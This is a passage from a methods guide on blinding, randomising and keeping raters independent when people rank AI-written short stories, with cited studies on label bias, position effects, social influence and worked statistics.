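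Readers rated the ChatGPT stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026), and believing that a human wrote a story raised its ratings by about 3%. The highest ratings therefore went to ChatGPT stories that readers believed were written by humans. The label result is more reliable than the comparison between human and AI writing, because every story appeared under both labels. That comparison used only three stories of each kind, and three different human stories might have reversed it.

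### Labels and choices between two texts

Haverals and Martin measured choices instead of scores, which brings their experiment closest to a ranking. They took 30 pieces from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French author Raymond Queneau retells one trivial incident in many different styles, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people each saw five pairs and picked the passage that better matched the named style. One group saw no labels, another saw true labels, and a third saw the labels swapped, so that GPT-4's version appeared under Queneau's name. The researchers put the same task to 13 language models. These are the shares that chose GPT-4's passage:

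| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |

People who saw no labels slightly preferred GPT-4's passages, while people who saw true labels showed no clear preference. Moving the "human" label from one passage to the other shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points.

Queneau's fame may explain part of that shift, since one label named him and his translator while the other read "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". Haverals and Martin repeated the test with plainer, matching labels and got much the same result, but only with language models as the judges. The question about style is also narrower than asking which story is better.

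The shift among the models was 34.3 points, and all 13 moved more than people did on average. With true labels, the models chose GPT-4's Cockney version in 9 of 39 trials. With the labels swapped, they chose it in 35 of 39. The labels also affected the reasons they gave. Some models praised the elaborate phonetic spelling in the version from Queneau's book when it was correctly labeled, but one called the same spelling "nearly incomprehensible" when the labels were swapped. A researcher who uses an LLM judge therefore has to blind it as carefully as a person, including by removing any system names from the files it receives.

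Labels showing who wrote a story can also remove an advantage that AI stories have when readers don't know the source. *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency* asked people how much empathy they felt for personal stories. Without labels, people felt more empathy for a story ChatGPT wrote in response to their own than for a human story (Cohen's *d* = 0.47), but with labels there was no significant difference. When the ChatGPT stories came from a ready-made collection, people felt more empathy for the human ones even without labels (*d* = 0.24), and labels widened the gap to 0.60.

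Labels may affect readers' stated judgements of a story more than their behaviour. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people a story labelled as written by a human or by an AI. The AI label lowered their assessments but not the time they spent reading or the money and work they would give to finish the story. A ranking is a stated judgement, so labels may affect it too.

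All of these experiments compared a human author with AI. None tested how people respond when they see one company's model named beside another's, the comparison that matters most in a contest between models. The effect could be larger or smaller than the ones above, but hiding the names takes almost no effort.

### How a source shows through

A story can reveal its source even after the label is removed. Some chatbots introduce the story or close with an offer to write a sequel. One may put its title in bold, while another never gives a title. Models also reuse particular character names, phrases and ways of ending. Linguistic analysis described in the Macau Daily Times found that AI stories tended to have longer sentences and paragraphs than human ones, and less variety of style.

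Researchers can standardize some of these cues but must leave others alone, because editing those would change what raters are supposed to judge.

| Cue | What researchers can do | Effect on the writing |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot remarks around the story | Delete them | None |
| Typeface, bold type, line spacing | Convert every story to the same plain format | None, unless the layout is part of the story |
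| Spelling conventions and style of quotation marks | Convert to one standard | Almost none |
| Titles | Remove them all, or request one from every system | Slight, since a good title adds something |
| Length | Set a narrow range in the prompt | None if set beforehand; cutting a finished story damages it |
| Dashes and other habits of punctuation | Leave them | Changes would alter the rhythm |
| Stock phrases, names and endings | Leave them | They are part of the writing |

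Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams dealt with remarks, titles and spacing but set no length limit for the models, whose stories ran from 23 to 1,223 words. They had suggested 250 to 1,200 words to the human writers, who were creative writing students, so raters were unlikely to think that one of them had written a 23-word story.

Whoever cleans up the stories should follow written rules and apply them to every text, including those written by people. An editor who knows the sources might fix stray asterisks only in stories from a source they favour. Keeping the originals lets others check what changed.

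Using new codes for each story set doesn't stop raters from recognising a model's habits. After ten sets, a rater may notice that one of the four stories always ends with somebody watching the sun come up. Even without knowing which model writes these endings, the rater can form an opinion of it that influences later rankings. Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams avoided this because each rater read only one story by each model, but that design requires more raters. To collect five rankings for each of 25 story sets, a study needs five raters if everyone reads every set, and 125 if everyone reads only one.

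### Asking raters to guess

Researchers can check whether the blinding worked by asking raters who they think wrote each story. They have to ask after all the rankings are in, because raters who expect the question will start looking for clues. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), participants rated the quality of the writing, then said whether they thought AI had generated the stories, and only then learned the answer.

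Suppose that raters make 100 guesses among four models. Someone guessing at random is right a quarter of the time, so about 25 guesses should be right by luck. The standard error of that number is

√(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 4.3

If 40 guesses are right, that is 15 more than expected by chance, or about 3.5 standard errors. Luck alone would produce at least 40 right guesses in fewer than one in a thousand tries, so some raters evidently recognised something.

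That calculation treats the guesses as independent. If raters instead match four names to the four stories in a set, using each name once, their answers are linked, since anyone who gets three right must also get the fourth. This raises the standard error for 25 sets to 5. Forty right answers are then 3 standard errors above chance, which is still strong evidence. A small panel can't show whether the blinding held or failed. Three raters who each match one set would get 3 of their 12 answers right by luck on average, with a standard error of 1.7, so even 6 right answers would be weak evidence.

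The total also doesn't show which raters recognised the sources. Suppose ten raters guess the sources of ten stories each. If two raters get everything right and the other eight guess blindly, the expected total is 20 + 20 = 40, even though blinding failed completely for two raters and held for the rest. Researchers should therefore report each rater's guesses separately and check whether the final order changes when they exclude the raters who recognised the sources.

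When raters guess whether each story is by a human or an AI, the share of right answers depends on the mix of stories. A rater with 12 AI stories and one human story could answer "AI" for all of them and be right 92% of the time. People also lean towards one answer. In *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, which tested general and scientific texts instead of fiction, participants tended to answer "human", so they were right about 61% of the human texts but only 53% of the AI texts. Researchers need to report the two figures separately, because the average of 57% would change with the proportions of human and AI texts.

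Results elsewhere vary with the material. Participants in *A moral Turing test* (2026) could tell human from AI justifications of moral choices more often than chance, though less than 75% of the time. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found that people couldn't reliably detect AI news articles written by any of six models. Participants answered on a continuous scale, which helps separate confident identifications from uncertain ones. For fiction, the fantasy author Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words on his blog and asked readers to rate them and guess their origin. Readers couldn't reliably tell, and they preferred the AI stories, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*.

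Sears and Weisberg ran two experiments in which about 900 people guessed whether stories were written by humans or AI, and concluded that participants did no better than chance. Il Foglio reports that 39% of answers were right in one experiment and 52% in the other. If each answer was a simple choice between human and AI, 39% is too low for pure guesswork, which would give about 50%. It would mean that readers noticed a difference between the stories but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Weisberg's suggested explanation, in The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), is that people underestimate AI because they assume creative writing takes human qualities such as lived experience. Readers who think the better story is human may then give it extra credit, so wrong guesses can bias a ranking just as right ones can.

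Correct guesses are also hard to interpret. If most raters think Ash is the best model, and Ash did write the best story, many will name Ash because of the story's quality, without recognising its style. Asking raters for a reason helps a little, since "it always ends at sunrise" suggests they recognised the style, while "it was the best one" suggests they inferred the source from the quality.

### Bias or taste

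Some raters recognise AI writing and dislike it. If they put a recognisable story last, researchers have to decide whether the ranking is biased or whether the story is worse. The argument for bias runs like this:

1. A story's source is not part of its quality.
2. Readers think less of a text when they believe that AI wrote it.
3. A recognisable style gives readers that belief.
4. So a recognisable story ranks lower partly because of its source, and not because of its quality.

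Raj and colleagues' experiments provide good support for the claim that readers rate a story lower when they believe AI wrote it. Researchers can use the guessing question to check whether style reveals the source in their own study. People dispute whether a story's source is separate from its quality. Raj and colleagues found that readers penalised AI work largely because it seemed less authentic, and many readers would say that authenticity is part of what makes a story good. Il Foglio calls that view an aesthetic prejudice. A contest between models can leave the question open, because none of the stories comes from lived experience.

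The conclusion applies to only part of the low rank. Telling readers outright that AI wrote the text lowered ratings by about 6% in Raj and colleagues' experiments and about 3% in Sears and Weisberg's. A hunch would presumably lower them less, although someone who works out the source unaided may hold the belief more firmly. If a story recognisable as AI-written loses by a wide margin, belief about its source probably explains little of the loss.

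People who defend the dislike as taste argue that style is part of the text. A reader who sees the same consoling last line for the fifth time is bored by the line, and would be just as bored if a person had written it. On this view, a blind ranking is meant to record these reactions, and a researcher who treated them as contamination would be discarding the differences between the systems.

This depends on whether the reader would be just as bored if the author were human. One of the Queneau exercises, which bans the letter *e*, provides a small test. GPT-4 broke the rule nine times. With true labels, 12 of 31 people chose GPT-4's version, but only 6 of 33 did when they believed that a person had written it. Readers were therefore no more forgiving of a supposed human author. But a broken rule is easy to see, and a label could have more effect on how readers judge a tired phrase.

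A direct test would cross style with label, much as Sears and Weisberg crossed authorship with label. Suppose a plain story scores 5.8 under a human label, while a story full of AI mannerisms scores 5.0 under a human label and 4.7 under an AI label. The mannerisms then lower the score by 0.8 points, which is a judgement of quality, and the belief that an AI wrote the story lowers it by another 0.3, which is bias. The method works only if readers notice the false label and believe it.

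Even the 0.8 would depend on who was reading and when. A phrase that seems fresh to someone who seldom uses a chatbot may be unbearable to someone who reads its output all day. Being tired of the phrase is no more a bias than being tired of a cliché, but it means that a panel of heavy users and a panel of newcomers could rank the same stories differently even if both were perfectly blind.

When every story in the study comes from a model, researchers can simply tell the raters so. Recognising an AI style then gives a rater no new information, and a general distaste for AI applies equally to every story. That distaste would lower every score in a rating study, but it doesn't change the order in a ranking. Dislike of a particular style still affects the ranking, as it should, and the guessing check is still necessary for raters who have feelings about a particular company. If the set includes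 human stories, researchers don't have this option, and without a crossed experiment they can't tell how much of the gap between human and model stories is due to the writing.

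## Random order: keeping position from deciding the ranking

The order in which raters read the stories can affect the ranking, even when they don't know who wrote them. Suppose that Ash and Birch have written two equally good stories, and that readers pick whichever story they read first 55% of the time. If Ash's story comes first in all 200 comparisons, Ash will win by about 110 to 90. That lead is only 1.4 standard errors from a tie, so researchers could still attribute it to luck. More data would make the problem worse, because with 2,000 comparisons Ash would lead by about 1,100 to 900, or 4.5 standard errors, and the researchers would confidently report a difference that doesn't exist.

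Tossing a coin before each comparison to decide which story comes first prevents this. Ash's story wins 55% of the time when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, and both orders are equally likely, so the expected result is 100 to 100.

### Which position helps

Most of the evidence about people comes from contests, and the favoured position varies between contests. The closest match to a blind story ranking is a round of the television show *The Great British Bake Off* in which everyone bakes the same dish from the same recipe. The judges taste the dishes in random order without knowing who made them, and rank them all. Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego (2025), in *Serial Position Bias Among Experts*, found that the judges favoured the first dish but not the last. Going first was worth about one place in a field of ten, according to *Order matters in the Great British Bakeoff and Japanese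 comedy competitions* (2025), a blog post about the research. After the first dish, position made no difference.

Asakawa, Nakamuro and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Does Order Distort Evaluation?*, found the opposite in Japan's largest piano competition. A computer shuffles the players, and the five judges know them only by number, mark them one at a time and may not discuss them. In records from 2004 to 2022, the first player scored 0.117 standard deviations lower than those who played eleventh or later. The disadvantage faded to almost nothing by the tenth player. It was about twice as large in events with nine players or fewer, and more experienced judges showed it too. Bruine de Bruin (2005), in *Save the last dance for me*, found that scores also rose steadily with position in the Eurovision Song Contest and in figure skating championships.

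Unkelbach and Memmert (2014), in *Serial Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, offer an explanation for some of this. Judges who don't yet know how good the field is avoid extreme marks, so they mark excellent early performances too low and poor ones too high. Going first is therefore a disadvantage in a strong field. The same idea could explain why the first act on a Japanese comedy show received a share of the vote about 9% higher than acts in the middle. Half the acts on that show got through, so a yes vote may have been the cautious choice. The explanation is harder to apply to the baking judges, who couldn't rank anything until they had tasted every dish.

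Because the direction of the position effect changes with the task, researchers can't apply a correction from one of these contests to stories. They need an order that favours no system, whichever position helps.

### Contrast and tiredness

A story's rating can also depend on the story before it. In Olympic synchronised diving, judges gave higher scores to divers who followed a weak dive and lower scores to those who followed a great one, as a researcher explains in PsyPost. Psychologists call this a contrast effect. The piano judges tended to do the opposite, marking a player higher after a strong performance. A quiet story might seem subtle or dull after a melodramatic one, so the comparison would be unfair if Ash's stories always followed Birch's.

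Tiredness builds up over a whole session. Pei, Wang and Li (2023) analysed over 30 million grading records from a large public university and found that work marked later received lower scores, harsher comments and more complaints from students about the marking. Georgetown University's *Unintended consequences of order of grading* puts the difference at 3 to 4 points out of 100. The software listed students alphabetically by surname, so the same students received lower scores each time. According to The Hechinger Report, the pattern reversed for the few instructors who marked from Z to A, so differences in the students' work are unlikely to explain it.

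Long sessions don't always have this effect. Asakawa and colleagues found that marks didn't fall late in an event. Pulse and heart activity readings from 106 judges showed no clear build-up of fatigue, though the equipment couldn't detect mental tiredness.

Harsher marking late in the day affects rankings less than it affects grades, because every set contains a story by every system and a stricter rater is stricter with all of them. Carelessness is a bigger worry because it makes the later rankings noisier, and a session of up to 150 minutes, as in Asano and Bastos's study, is long enough for raters to become careless.

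### What to shuffle

The order of stories within a set matters most, because it decides which system gets the favoured position. Each rater needs a new random order for each set. If a rater's stories were shuffled the same way in every set, one system, such as Ash, might always come first for that rater.

The sequence of prompts needs shuffling as well. If everyone starts with the locksmith stories and finishes with the orchard stories, they always rank the orchard stories when they are most tired. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025), a study of detective stories, gave each participant a random reading order to control for learning and fatigue.

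When two stories appear side by side, researchers also have to randomise which one goes on the left, because people reading English usually start there and some may prefer one side of the screen. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven undergraduates compared 60 pairs of stories side by side, in random order. This layout doesn't guarantee the reading order, since a rater can start on the right or scroll straight to the shortest story. Showing the stories one at a time on the first reading avoids this problem.

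Some studies restrict the random order. *When a Story Feels Like Mine* (2026) had 12 raters score 22 stories each for humour. Most of the stories came in a funny and a plain version, and the study kept the two apart so that raters would be less likely to compare them directly. A ranking requires direct comparison, so all the stories for one prompt need to appear together, with only their order randomized.

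### A fresh shuffle or a balanced plan

Four stories can appear in 24 different orders. Picking one at random for each rater is simple and works with any number of raters, but a small panel can get an uneven mix of orders. With five raters, there is a 41% chance that one of the four stories comes first for at least three of them.

Counterbalancing removes that risk by fixing the orders so that each story appears equally often in each position. The obvious plan is to rotate the stories: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC. Each story then takes each position once, but B comes directly after A in three of the four orders, so any contrast between those two stories nearly always works in the same direction. This plan is better:

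| Rater | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Every column contains all four letters, so each story still takes each position once. The neighbouring pairs in each row are AB, BD and DC for rater 1, BC, CA and AD for rater 2, CD, DB and BA for rater 3, and DA, AC and CB for rater 4. These are all twelve possible ordered pairs, so each story comes directly after every other story exactly once. Rater 3's order is also rater 1's backwards, and rater 4's is rater 2's backwards, so each story comes somewhere before any other for exactly two of the four raters.

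Statisticians call this a balanced Latin square. It works better than shuffling when the panel is small and the number of raters is a multiple of four. Eight raters, for example, would use each row twice. The researchers should still assign letters to systems and rows to raters at random. Three raters can't balance the order within one set, but they can balance it across four sets if each rater uses a different row for each set and every system keeps the same letter throughout.

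The plan works less well when raters are likely to drop out, because each missing rater leaves a gap in it. It also grows quickly with the number of stories, and five stories need ten rows. With fifty raters and four stories, shuffling is usually good enough, since each story will come first 12 or 13 times, give or take three.

A pair of stories has only two possible orders, so a study can show both. *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026) did this with 120 pairs of story continuations. Five people judged each pair in each order, giving 1,200 judgements.

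### How much position sways people comparing AI texts

The best-known human figure comes from *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a collection of about 9,000 comparisons between pairs of chatbot answers. Annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%; the rest were ties. Excluding ties, the second answer won about 53% of the time, a slightly smaller lean than in the example with Ash and Birch.

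Wang and colleagues caution that this may not be a position effect, because stronger models may have written more of the second answers. They also suggest that the answer annotators read last may have left a stronger impression. The annotators also favoured the second answer when they scored the answers individually, by 39.3% to 33.9%, but this doesn't settle the question because they scored both in the same sitting. Deciding the order of each pair by coin toss would have made the first explanation very unlikely. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a newer collection with 40,476 comparisons, also shows only a slight lean, and its researchers mention the same two possible causes.

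A direct test of position bias is to show the same person the same pair in both orders. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo and colleagues did this with 75 crowd workers, who each judged 15 pairs of answers to questions twice. A worker who picked whichever answer came first both times had chosen a different answer each time. The researchers counted how often workers picked the first position both times and how often they picked the last, but for people they report only the larger figure, 20%.

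Inconsistent workers could produce that whole 20% without any position bias. Someone tossing a coin would pick the first answer twice in 25% of pairs and the last answer twice in another 25%. The gap between the two figures is more informative. A reader who picks the first of two equal stories 55% of the time will pick the first one twice in about 30% of pairs and the last one twice in about 20%, and only the 10-point difference reflects position.

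Neither result concerns fiction, but both suggest that position has a modest effect on people. In contrast, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that LLM judges reversed up to 53% of their verdicts when two summaries swapped places. Even a modest effect can change the ranking of strong systems when the gaps between them are small. Asano and Bastos's four versions, for example, differed by less than a fifth of a place in mean rank.

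### Random order turns bias into noise

In the opening example, randomising spreads readers' errors equally across Ash and Birch, but it doesn't make any single judgement fairer, because readers still favour the story they read first. Wang and Pananjady (2022) make the same point about sports in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*. A random draw is fair on average, but each competition uses only one draw, and somebody has to go first. Similarly, one rater's ranking of one story set uses only one random order.

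The noise that remains after randomizing the order also makes real differences look smaller. Suppose 70% of attentive readers prefer Ash's story, but three in ten readers always pick whichever story comes first. With random order, Ash wins 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 50% = 64% of comparisons, rather than the 70% it would win if every reader were attentive.

If the researchers record the position of every story, they can estimate the effect instead of leaving it in the noise. As *DIAL* (2026) notes, the Bradley-Terry model can take display order into account. One version adds a number *g* for the advantage of going first:

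P(first story wins) = *g* × a ÷ (*g* × a + b)

Here *a* is the worth of the story shown first and *b* the worth of the other. If *g* is 1, position doesn't matter. Suppose that Ash wins 65 of 100 comparisons when its story comes first and 55 of 100 when it comes second. The odds in its favour are 65 ÷ 35 = 1.86 and 55 ÷ 45 = 1.22. Multiplying the two and taking the square root gives 1.51, the odds with position removed, so readers prefer Ash about 60% of the time. Dividing the first by the second and taking the square root gives *g* = 1.23, which means that readers would pick the first of two equal stories about 55% of the time. If Ash's story had always come first, the researchers would have only the 65 wins and couldn't tell how many were due to the writing rather than the position.

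A small study can't measure *g* precisely. A study needs nearly 800 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting a 55% preference for the first story, so finding no significant position effect in 200 comparisons is only weak evidence that there is none.

Wang and Pananjady propose a correction for scores given one at a time. Their model assumes that a judge scores each item by comparing it with those already seen. A 7 for the tenth story therefore shows how it compares with the nine before it, but a 7 for the first shows very little. Their method estimates the most likely ranking from the scores and positions, and it often did better than sorting by score in simulations and with crowd workers.

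### Letting raters change their minds

Raters could correct some order effects if they were allowed to revise their rankings. Wang and Pananjady caution that revising requires judges to remember earlier performances accurately and lets a judge with a favourite go back and mark down its rivals. Both problems are smaller for blind story rankings. Raters can reread a story, unlike a live skating routine, and they will find it harder to protect a favourite system if they don't know which story it wrote.

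However, letting judges revise their marks doesn't remove the effect of order. The piano judges could change earlier marks, and the first player was still at a disadvantage. In 2023 Asakawa and colleagues also ran a trial in which judges on randomly chosen dates received a leaflet describing the effect and its size. Afterwards, 24.3% of the judges who answered a survey said they had re-marked the first player at the end, but the trial found no clear overall reduction in the disadvantage. The disadvantage may have shrunk by about half in the most advanced classes. Warm-up performances, which the judges marked but which didn't count, made no reliable difference either.

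For stories, it is sensible to let raters reread and reorder a set until they submit it, then lock it. Reopening old sets would help little, because a ranking compares stories only within a set. It would also let raters who have learned to recognise one system's habits apply that knowledge to earlier rankings. Reopening is more useful for scores, because a rater may realise only after several sets that the first few scores were too cautious. Researchers who save each rater's first and final rankings can also check whether rereading mostly moves the stories shown first.

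## Independent judgement without discussion

Raters are independent when each judges the stories without discussing them or knowing the others' judgements. Hiding the source doesn't ensure this. Suppose a panel knows the locksmith stories only by their codes, and one rater remarks that 27 is the only one with a proper ending. The others still don't know who wrote it, but they will probably read it more kindly. A rater can also be independent without being blind, for example if they know the source of each story but never hear what anyone else thought.

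The consensual assessment technique requires raters to judge separately because it uses their agreement as evidence of creativity, and raters who discuss the work may agree only because of the discussion. Separate judging also matters for averaging, because when raters influence one another, their average is less accurate than the size of the panel suggests.

### How shared errors add up

A rater's score for a story is the average score that a very large number of similar raters would give if they all worked alone, plus this rater's own error. The error might come from a generous mood or a skipped paragraph. Averaging over a panel cancels much of the error if the raters' mistakes are unrelated, but it can't cancel a mistake they all share.

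Let *s*² be the variance of one rater's error and *r* the correlation between the errors of any two raters. The sum of *k* errors has a variance made up of *k* terms of *s*² and *k*(*k* − 1) terms of *rs*². Dividing the sum by *k* to get the mean divides the variance by *k*², which leaves

error variance of the mean = s²(1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k

The average of five raters therefore has an error variance of 0.2*s*² if their errors are uncorrelated, but 0.6*s*² if they correlate at 0.5. The table gives other cases as multiples of *s*².

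| Raters | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 |

The formula is equivalent to *rs*² + (1 − *r*)*s*² ÷ *k*. More raters shrink only the second term, so the error variance never falls below *rs*². Adding one rater to a panel of *k* lowers it by (1 − *r*)*s*² ÷ (*k*(*k* + 1)). A sixth rater lowers it by 0.033*s*² when the errors are unrelated and by half as much when they correlate at 0.5. Two raters who work separately and have unrelated errors give a slightly lower error variance than a hundred whose errors correlate at 0.5, so keeping raters apart is usually cheaper than hiring more.

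Researchers may not notice when raters share errors, because shared errors make a panel look more reliable. Suppose that the real differences between stories have the same variance as one rater's errors. The scores of two independent raters then correlate at 0.5, and a panel of five has a coefficient alpha of 0.83. If the raters' errors correlate at 0.5, their scores correlate at 0.75 and alpha rises to 0.94. But real differences between the stories then account for only 62.5% of the variation in the panel's averages, down from 83%.

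Researchers can't tell from a single panel's scores whether raters agree because they share an error or because they noticed the same merit. They would need to see whether several panels that had no contact with each other reached the same result.

### How many raters

If raters are independent, the number needed depends on how closely they agree. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, ran the study of 106 students mentioned earlier, in which a high alpha depended on the size of the panel. They also had ten published poets rate the same very short science-fiction poems. The standard formula for a panel of any size is

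reliability of k raters = kc ÷ (1 + (k − 1)c)

where *c* is the average correlation between two raters' scores. The students' alpha of .935 implies a *c* of about 0.12, so it would take 18 of them to reach the conventional .70. The poets' alpha of .832 implies a *c* of about 0.33, so five poets would be enough. Among the experts who rated the eighth-graders' stories, the average correlation was .76, and a single rater would have passed.

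The formula is misleading if raters confer. Talking raises *c*, so the formula gives a smaller number of raters even though the panel has become less accurate. Reaching .70 shows only that the panel can tell these particular stories apart. When comparing systems, it is often better to spend money on extra prompts than on extra raters, as the calculation from Asano and Bastos's study showed.

### What other people's choices do to taste

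*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports the best-known experiment with separate groups. On a website built for the study, 14,341 people, most of them recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers split everyone else among eight "worlds", in which visitors also saw how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Every world had the same songs, started with no downloads and received the same kind of visitor.

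Visitors within each world seemed to agree more about which songs were good, because popular songs took a larger share of the downloads there than in the group without counts. But the worlds differed from one another more than random halves of that group did. Songs that did best without counts rarely flopped and those that did worst rarely became hits, while the rest could finish almost anywhere. Shared errors produce this pattern, in which people within a group agree closely but another group wouldn't reach the same result.

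Both effects grew in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads. Part of that growth may be a position effect, since the popular songs were now at the top of the page.

The size of these effects doesn't carry over to story rankings. Visitors chose which songs to listen to, so a song with a high download count could gain listeners without anyone's opinion of it changing. In a ranking study, every rater reads every story. Other differences suggest that influence could be stronger among raters who discuss the stories. Visitors saw only a number and couldn't share opinions, and Salganik and colleagues expect influence to be far stronger outside the experiment. A rater who hears a respected colleague explain why story 27 is the best has much more to follow than a download count.

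*Leading the Herd astray* describes an experiment with 12,207 participants in which visitors saw songs in a reversed popularity order. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the reversal didn't hold for the market as a whole. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* explains that a better option can recover if enough people resist the popular choice, because their choices encourage others to do the same. This requires many people choosing in turn, so a panel of five is too small for it.

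People seem to rely on popularity mainly when they have no strong view. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues had 1,008 people choose small images to edit. They estimated that showing each image's popularity raised the share of choices that followed popularity from 5.1% to 26.3%. Random choices fell from 43.0% to 25.7%, while choices based on the image changed little, from 48.9% to 44.8%. The participants were trying to make images that others would pick, so some followed popularity as a strategy. If raters behave similarly, influence from other raters will do the most harm when strong systems have written stories of nearly equal quality.

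In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly changed the ratings of 101,281 written comments on a news site over five months (MIT News, *How online ratings affect your judgment*). A fake positive rating made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25%. Readers tended to correct fake negative ratings.

Experiments with fiction are smaller. Daid (2015), in *Research Bulletin*, describes two by Randi Shedlosky-Shoemaker and colleagues, who used a short story by Bel Kaufman. In one, 106 students read either favourable or unfavourable reviews before the story, and those who saw favourable reviews wrote more positive comments. In the other, 163 people read the verdicts of two earlier groups, and those who saw unfavourable verdicts criticised the same things as the earlier readers. A rater who hears another rater's complaint may therefore adopt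 the reason as well as the verdict, which makes their agreement look even more convincing.

Childress and Friedkin's *Cultural Reception and Production* followed 18 book clubs that read the same new novel, Cornelia Nixon's *Jarrettsville*. Members agreed not to talk about the book before the meeting, and rated it privately just before and just after their discussion. The average rating fell from 68.0 to 61.3 out of 100. About 66% of members lowered their rating, 23% raised it and 11% left it unchanged, and no club reached a consensus. Criticism seems to have spread further than praise in these discussions, unlike on the news site, where praise spread more easily. One possible reason is that a club member can point to a weak chapter, while a downvote comes without an explanation.

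No comparison group rated the novel twice without discussing it, so some of the fall in ratings may have come from members reconsidering on their own. However, Childress and Friedkin predicted the second ratings from everyone's first ratings and members' reports of how much each of the others had influenced them. Once they included that prediction, a member's own first rating added nothing significant. The clubs read only one book, so it is unclear whether discussion would change the ranking of several. The ranking would stay the same if discussion lowered every story's rating equally.

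### Settling differences by talking

*BabyStories* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used human preferences to train small language models. Two graduate students picked the best and the worst of four machine-written stories for each of 100 prompts. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was .4657, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The students then discussed each example until they agreed, and the 100 answers supplied 500 pairs of stories for training.

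When raters discuss their choices until they agree, their agreement is no evidence that other readers would choose the same stories. Zhao and colleagues rightly report the agreement from before the discussion, but their final data don't distinguish the sets on which both students initially chose the same story from those on which one gave way. Two raters also can't form a majority when they disagree, so the more confident one may decide. For comparing systems, it would be better to keep both answers and give each student's favourite half a vote, which records their disagreement.

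*StoryAlign* used a safer arrangement for one of its tests. Two annotators separately ranked 16 stories per prompt, and a senior annotator settled any inconsistencies. This keeps the two original rankings independent. The senior annotator's judgement counts as a third independent one only if they read the disputed stories before seeing the other two rankings.

### Asking people to confirm a ranking

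Most of the all-machine sets in *StoryAlign* went through a different procedure. Four language models scored the stories in each of 624 sets. In 230 sets the models' rankings differed too much, so people ranked the stories. In the other 394, any two models typically put at least 80% of story pairs in the same order. Annotators saw these stories already ranked and had to confirm that the higher ones were better. If an annotator couldn't decide, the models' order stood.

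That rule alone can inflate the apparent agreement between people and models. Suppose an annotator working alone would choose the models' favourite in 50% of sets, choose another story in 20% and be unable to decide in 30%. If the annotator had to pick anyway and chose the models' favourite in half of the undecided sets, the data would match the models in 65% of sets. Under the confirmation rule, they would match in 80% even if seeing the order didn't sway the annotator, and in more if it did.

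An LLM scoring method later picked the officially best story in 94% of the all-machine sets, but in only 54% of the sets that included a human story. Annotators started from a suggested answer in both kinds of set: language models supplied it in the all-machine sets, and in the others annotators only checked whether the human story was the best. The suggestions can't explain most of the 94%, although the result looks circular. Even if every mismatch fell among the 230 sets that people ranked themselves, the method would have matched people in about 84% of those. The researchers' explanation for similar gaps, that language models favour machine-written stories, may account for more of the difference.

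Confirming a ranking took about 30% less time than ranking from scratch. The time saved may justify the trade-off for training data, but in a contest the human ranking is supposed to be a separate check on the LLM rankings. Researchers who already have LLM rankings could use them to decide which sets need extra raters, and still show every rater the stories in random order.

### Public votes

The Reddit votes that Fein and colleagues used come from a much larger crowd, but the voters aren't independent, because Reddit normally displays a story's score and lists popular stories higher. Fein and colleagues dropped stories with fewer than ten votes and kept only pairs in which the winner was the newer story, so that no story could win just by being online longer. They also required a clear margin, so a story with ten votes could lose only to one with at least 14.

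These filters remove a head start, but a newer story can still attract extra votes if its first few readers happen to like it. The 25% boost that Muchnik and colleagues found on the news site would lift a story from 10 votes to 12 or 13, most of the way to the required margin. The two sites differ, so the comparison is rough. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that social dynamics and an author's reputation can affect votes.

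Having many voters doesn't solve the problem. If their errors correlate at only 0.1, a hundred votes give about as much information as nine independent ones, and no number of votes gives more than ten would. The crowd workers mentioned earlier sided slightly more often than not with the program trained on these votes, so the votes do reflect something that separate readers value. The votes are better suited to training a scoring program than to deciding which of two strong systems writes better.

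### Raters who consult the same chatbot

Raters can lose their independence without hearing from each other. If they each paste the stories into the same chatbot and ask which is best, they get much the same advice.

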